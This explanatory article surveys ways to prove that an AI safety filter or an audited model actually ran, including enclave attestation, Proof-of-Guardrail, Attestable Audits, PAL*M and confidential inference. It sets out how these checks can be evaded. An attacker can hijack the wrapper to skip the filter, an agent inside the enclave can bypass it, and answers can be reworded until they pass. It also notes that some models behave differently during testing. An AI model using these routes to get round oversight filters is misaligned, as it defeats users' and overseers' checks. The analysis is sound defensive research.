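The enclave costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary server Jin and colleagues used for comparison, because all its software has to fit in memory. The difference is only about $130 a month. The enclave is this cheap partly because the language model and the content filter's classifier run elsewhere.

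### What a valid report leaves open

The signature is new for each response, but $m$ dates from when the wrapper loaded. An attacker who later hijacks the wrapper can make it skip the filter and still request valid reports.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a November 2026 break-in at NEAR AI, which sells private access to language models and relies on attestation. An attacker exploited flaws in its software to run malicious code inside a TEE. An outside company had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July and had flagged part of the weakness, but it missed both steps the attacker used. Publishing a wrapper's source code therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will find its bugs in time.

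Control-flow integrity could stop many hijacks, and HPCCFA's approach of holding output until a check passes could block the answer if the check fails. Both work best on compiled code. The prototype's filter is in a Python program, so a trace of the processor's jumps would mostly show the Python interpreter's activity. A small compiled wrapper would be easier to check, and a more privileged monitor could make the wrapper's code read-only after loading.

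The attestation also doesn't verify which classifier ran. The wrapper sent text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, an outside service that passes requests to companies hosting models. The measured code determines which service the wrapper contacts, and the wrapper can check that it has reached that service. But the report contains no hash of the classifier's weights, so the wrapper would still accept the results if the hosting company used altered weights or a different model.

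To close this gap, the host could run the classifier in a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU and sign each verdict together with a hash of the weights. Hashing the weights again in GPU memory would catch many later changes, and WarpGuard's launch records could show whether the right GPU kernels ran. The wrapper would have to check this evidence before acting on a verdict.

The private agent could also attack the wrapper from inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues warn that a bug might let the agent run commands there and bypass the filter. They propose letting developers add only prompts and other material that can't execute. This restriction is sensible but isn't enough for an agent with powerful tools, since a developer can write a prompt that instructs the agent to run a command. The wrapper's filter screens tool calls, but it can make mistakes.

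The program that requests reports is also a weak point, because it accepts any text it receives. If the agent could contact this program directly, the agent could get a valid report for an answer that the filter never checked. A monitor like PS-UIE could block unapproved compiled programs, but an approved interpreter could still run a malicious script. It would be better to put the agent in a separate enclave, or at a lower privilege level, and let only the filter's side request reports.

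This also depends on Amazon, which measures the wrapper and protects the signing key, so a report would be much weaker evidence about an agent that Amazon ran itself.

### Proof that a filter ran is not proof of safety

None of the runtime methods helps if the filter runs exactly as written and judges wrongly. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a set of conversations that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. Its precision on unsafe content was 0.59, meaning that 59% of the texts it flagged were really unsafe. Its recall was 0.54, meaning that it caught 54% of the unsafe texts. The usual combined score is

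$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.54}{0.59 + 0.54} \approx 0.56$$

At that rate, 46 of every 100 unsafe texts would get past the filter, and each could come with a valid report. Newer filters do better. OpenAI gives F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.80 on ToxicChat for the two sizes of its open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard, though the test conditions may differ. If precision and recall were both 0.80, the filter would still miss one unsafe text in five.

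Because the filter is open source, a dishonest developer can study it and write an agent whose answers get past it. The developer could also have the agent reword a false claim until the fact-checker accepts it. Loki missed 19% of false claims in the tests. If each wording had an independent 19% chance of passing, at least one of four would pass 57% of the time. The user would see only the version that passed. The wrapper could discourage this by including the number of rejected drafts in the signed report.

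Keeping the filter secret would make it harder to study, but would also prevent users from reading the code that $m$ identifies. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* suggests a compromise for a public agency that uses AI to score grant applications. Applicants can't see the scoring rules, but an independent auditor can check that the agency used the approved version. Chatbot users would similarly have to trust the auditor's opinion of the filter, though most would have to trust somebody's opinion anyway, since few will read the source code. Jin and colleagues expect researchers and other specialists to agree on which open-source filters are good enough.

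Sahara AI says the system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". But the report is still useful when the filter fails. If the agent gives a harmful answer, the user has signed evidence that this filter let it through, so the developer can't dismiss the answer as a forged screenshot.

### Attaching a test score to each answer

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an earlier system that attests the model instead of a filter. (The *Attestable Audit* paper of 2026 is separate work.) It has three stages, each of which runs in a TEE:

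1. **Preparation:** The model's owner can compress the model. The TEE signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
2. **Audit:** An auditor's test runs on the model. The TEE signs the result with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and publishes this in a public log. The owner doesn't see the test, and the auditor doesn't see the weights.
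3. **Use:** The TEE checks that the model's hash matches the audited one. Each answer then comes with a report that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

This gives the user some evidence about quality, unlike a proof that a filter ran. But a score describes average performance on a test, so a model that refuses 98% of dangerous test prompts may still answer the next one. Some models also behave differently during testing. The system needs a new audit whenever the weights change, whereas Proof-of-Guardrail lets a developer change the agent and keep the same filter.

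The prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model in a Nitro Enclave, without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, was 51.4%, compared with 58.9%. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches the figures for a CPU without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues think a version with confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. The enclave's low speed helps explain why someone might run a classifier of that size outside it.

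*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) does use a confidential GPU, an H100 attached to an Intel TDX virtual machine. For a single answer, the signed evidence covers hashes of the prompt, model, response and tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), along with the GPU's attestation. For a longer conversation, it also covers the earlier messages, since those affect the answer. Anyone with the evidence can check it later without contacting the server.

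PAL\*M reports overheads of 46% to 66% for a single prompt, but these are shares of the total time. Compared with running the model without PAL\*M, the slowdown is much larger:

| Model | One prompt | Session of 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 to 43.3 seconds | 227.0 to 256.2 seconds |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.1 to 40.6 seconds | 471.2 to 489.7 seconds |
| Phi-4-Mini | 13.4 to 29.9 seconds | 232.7 to 249.4 seconds |

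A single prompt therefore takes about two to three times as long, while a session takes 4% to 13% longer. Hashing accounts for nearly all the extra time, taking about 27 seconds for Llama with one prompt and 28 seconds with 50. Hashing the weights in parallel blocks should make this much faster.

Chantasantitam and colleagues verified their protocol mathematically with a program called Tamarin. The proof assumes that the TDX machine and the GPU form a single trusted unit, and the threat model leaves out physical attacks, including swapping the GPU. Like other load-time hashes, PAL\*M's hash of the model could miss a later change to the copy in GPU memory.

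PAL\*M could fill the classifier gap in Proof-of-Guardrail by showing which classifier produced a verdict, though it would not show that the verdict was right. PAL\*M says that new properties need only an extra measuring script. A script for the safety filter could hash the classifier, threshold, prompt and score, and the wrapper could include the result in its report.

### Refusing to run without approval

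Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) proposes a different design, in which most of the server is untrusted and handles only encrypted data. A small trusted program called the loader decrypts the model and the prompts and sends them to the AI chip. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's secure build system has signed after several engineers have reviewed them. A key server releases the decryption keys only to a loader that passes attestation.

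Anthropic mentions "requiring a signature from a safety classifier in order to run inference" as a possible future feature. If the classifier didn't sign a dangerous prompt, the loader wouldn't run the model on it. Users wouldn't need to check anything, and an outsider who stole the encrypted weights couldn't run an unfiltered copy without the key. The loader would still need a separate check on the model's answers, because a harmless-looking prompt can produce a dangerous answer.

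This was only a suggestion. The longer paper published with it, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), is about keeping data and weights secret and doesn't discuss safety filters. It lists bugs in the trusted program as a risk, which applies to the loader as well as to Proof-of-Guardrail's wrapper.

The scheme is also better at controlling a company's own systems than at proving anything to a regulator. According to the longer paper, a model normally exists unencrypted before the company prepares it for this kind of server. A dishonest company could run that copy elsewhere. Anthropic says it is exploring key servers managed by other parties, but these would help only if no usable copy of the weights existed outside the scheme.

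### What services attest today

Commercial services mostly use attestation to promise privacy. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that customers of its encrypted service can verify the server's environment and encryption key before sending data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish the software that runs its models so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. Chutes, another provider, lists boot measurements, CPU and GPU evidence, and a rule that only signed software images may run. Google Cloud offers tools that let a client confirm that a server is running authorized software before sending it an encrypted prompt.

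This evidence describes the server or the connection, not how an individual response was handled. If a service includes its filter in the measured software and publishes the source, customers can confirm that the filter was loaded, but they would still need something like Proof-of-Guardrail to show that it ran on a particular response.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) introduces Private Safety Processing, which looks for signs of misuse across a customer's related requests. OpenAI's staff receive the type and severity of a suspected problem, but not the prompts or answers. The announcement doesn't describe any signed evidence that would let a customer check which filter ran. In November, OpenAI began testing a separate service called Private Inference with a few customers. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report, noted at the time that OpenAI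 hadn't disclosed how the service works.

Unlike Proof-of-Guardrail's users, a company sending confidential documents to OpenAI may care less about whether the filter runs than about whether it reveals more than the promised signal. Measuring the filter's code could help check both. The alternative is often to let the provider keep the data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

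In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work in this area, argues that attestation can support strong filters without routine human access to conversations. The talk lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because every change to a measured filter changes its hash. A provider that discovers a new jailbreak will want to fix the filter within hours, but a careful customer won't accept the new hash until somebody has reviewed the code.

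A service also has to enforce its own checks. In November 2026, a breach became known at Phala, which sells AI inference that runs only inside TEEs. Miller found that the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.
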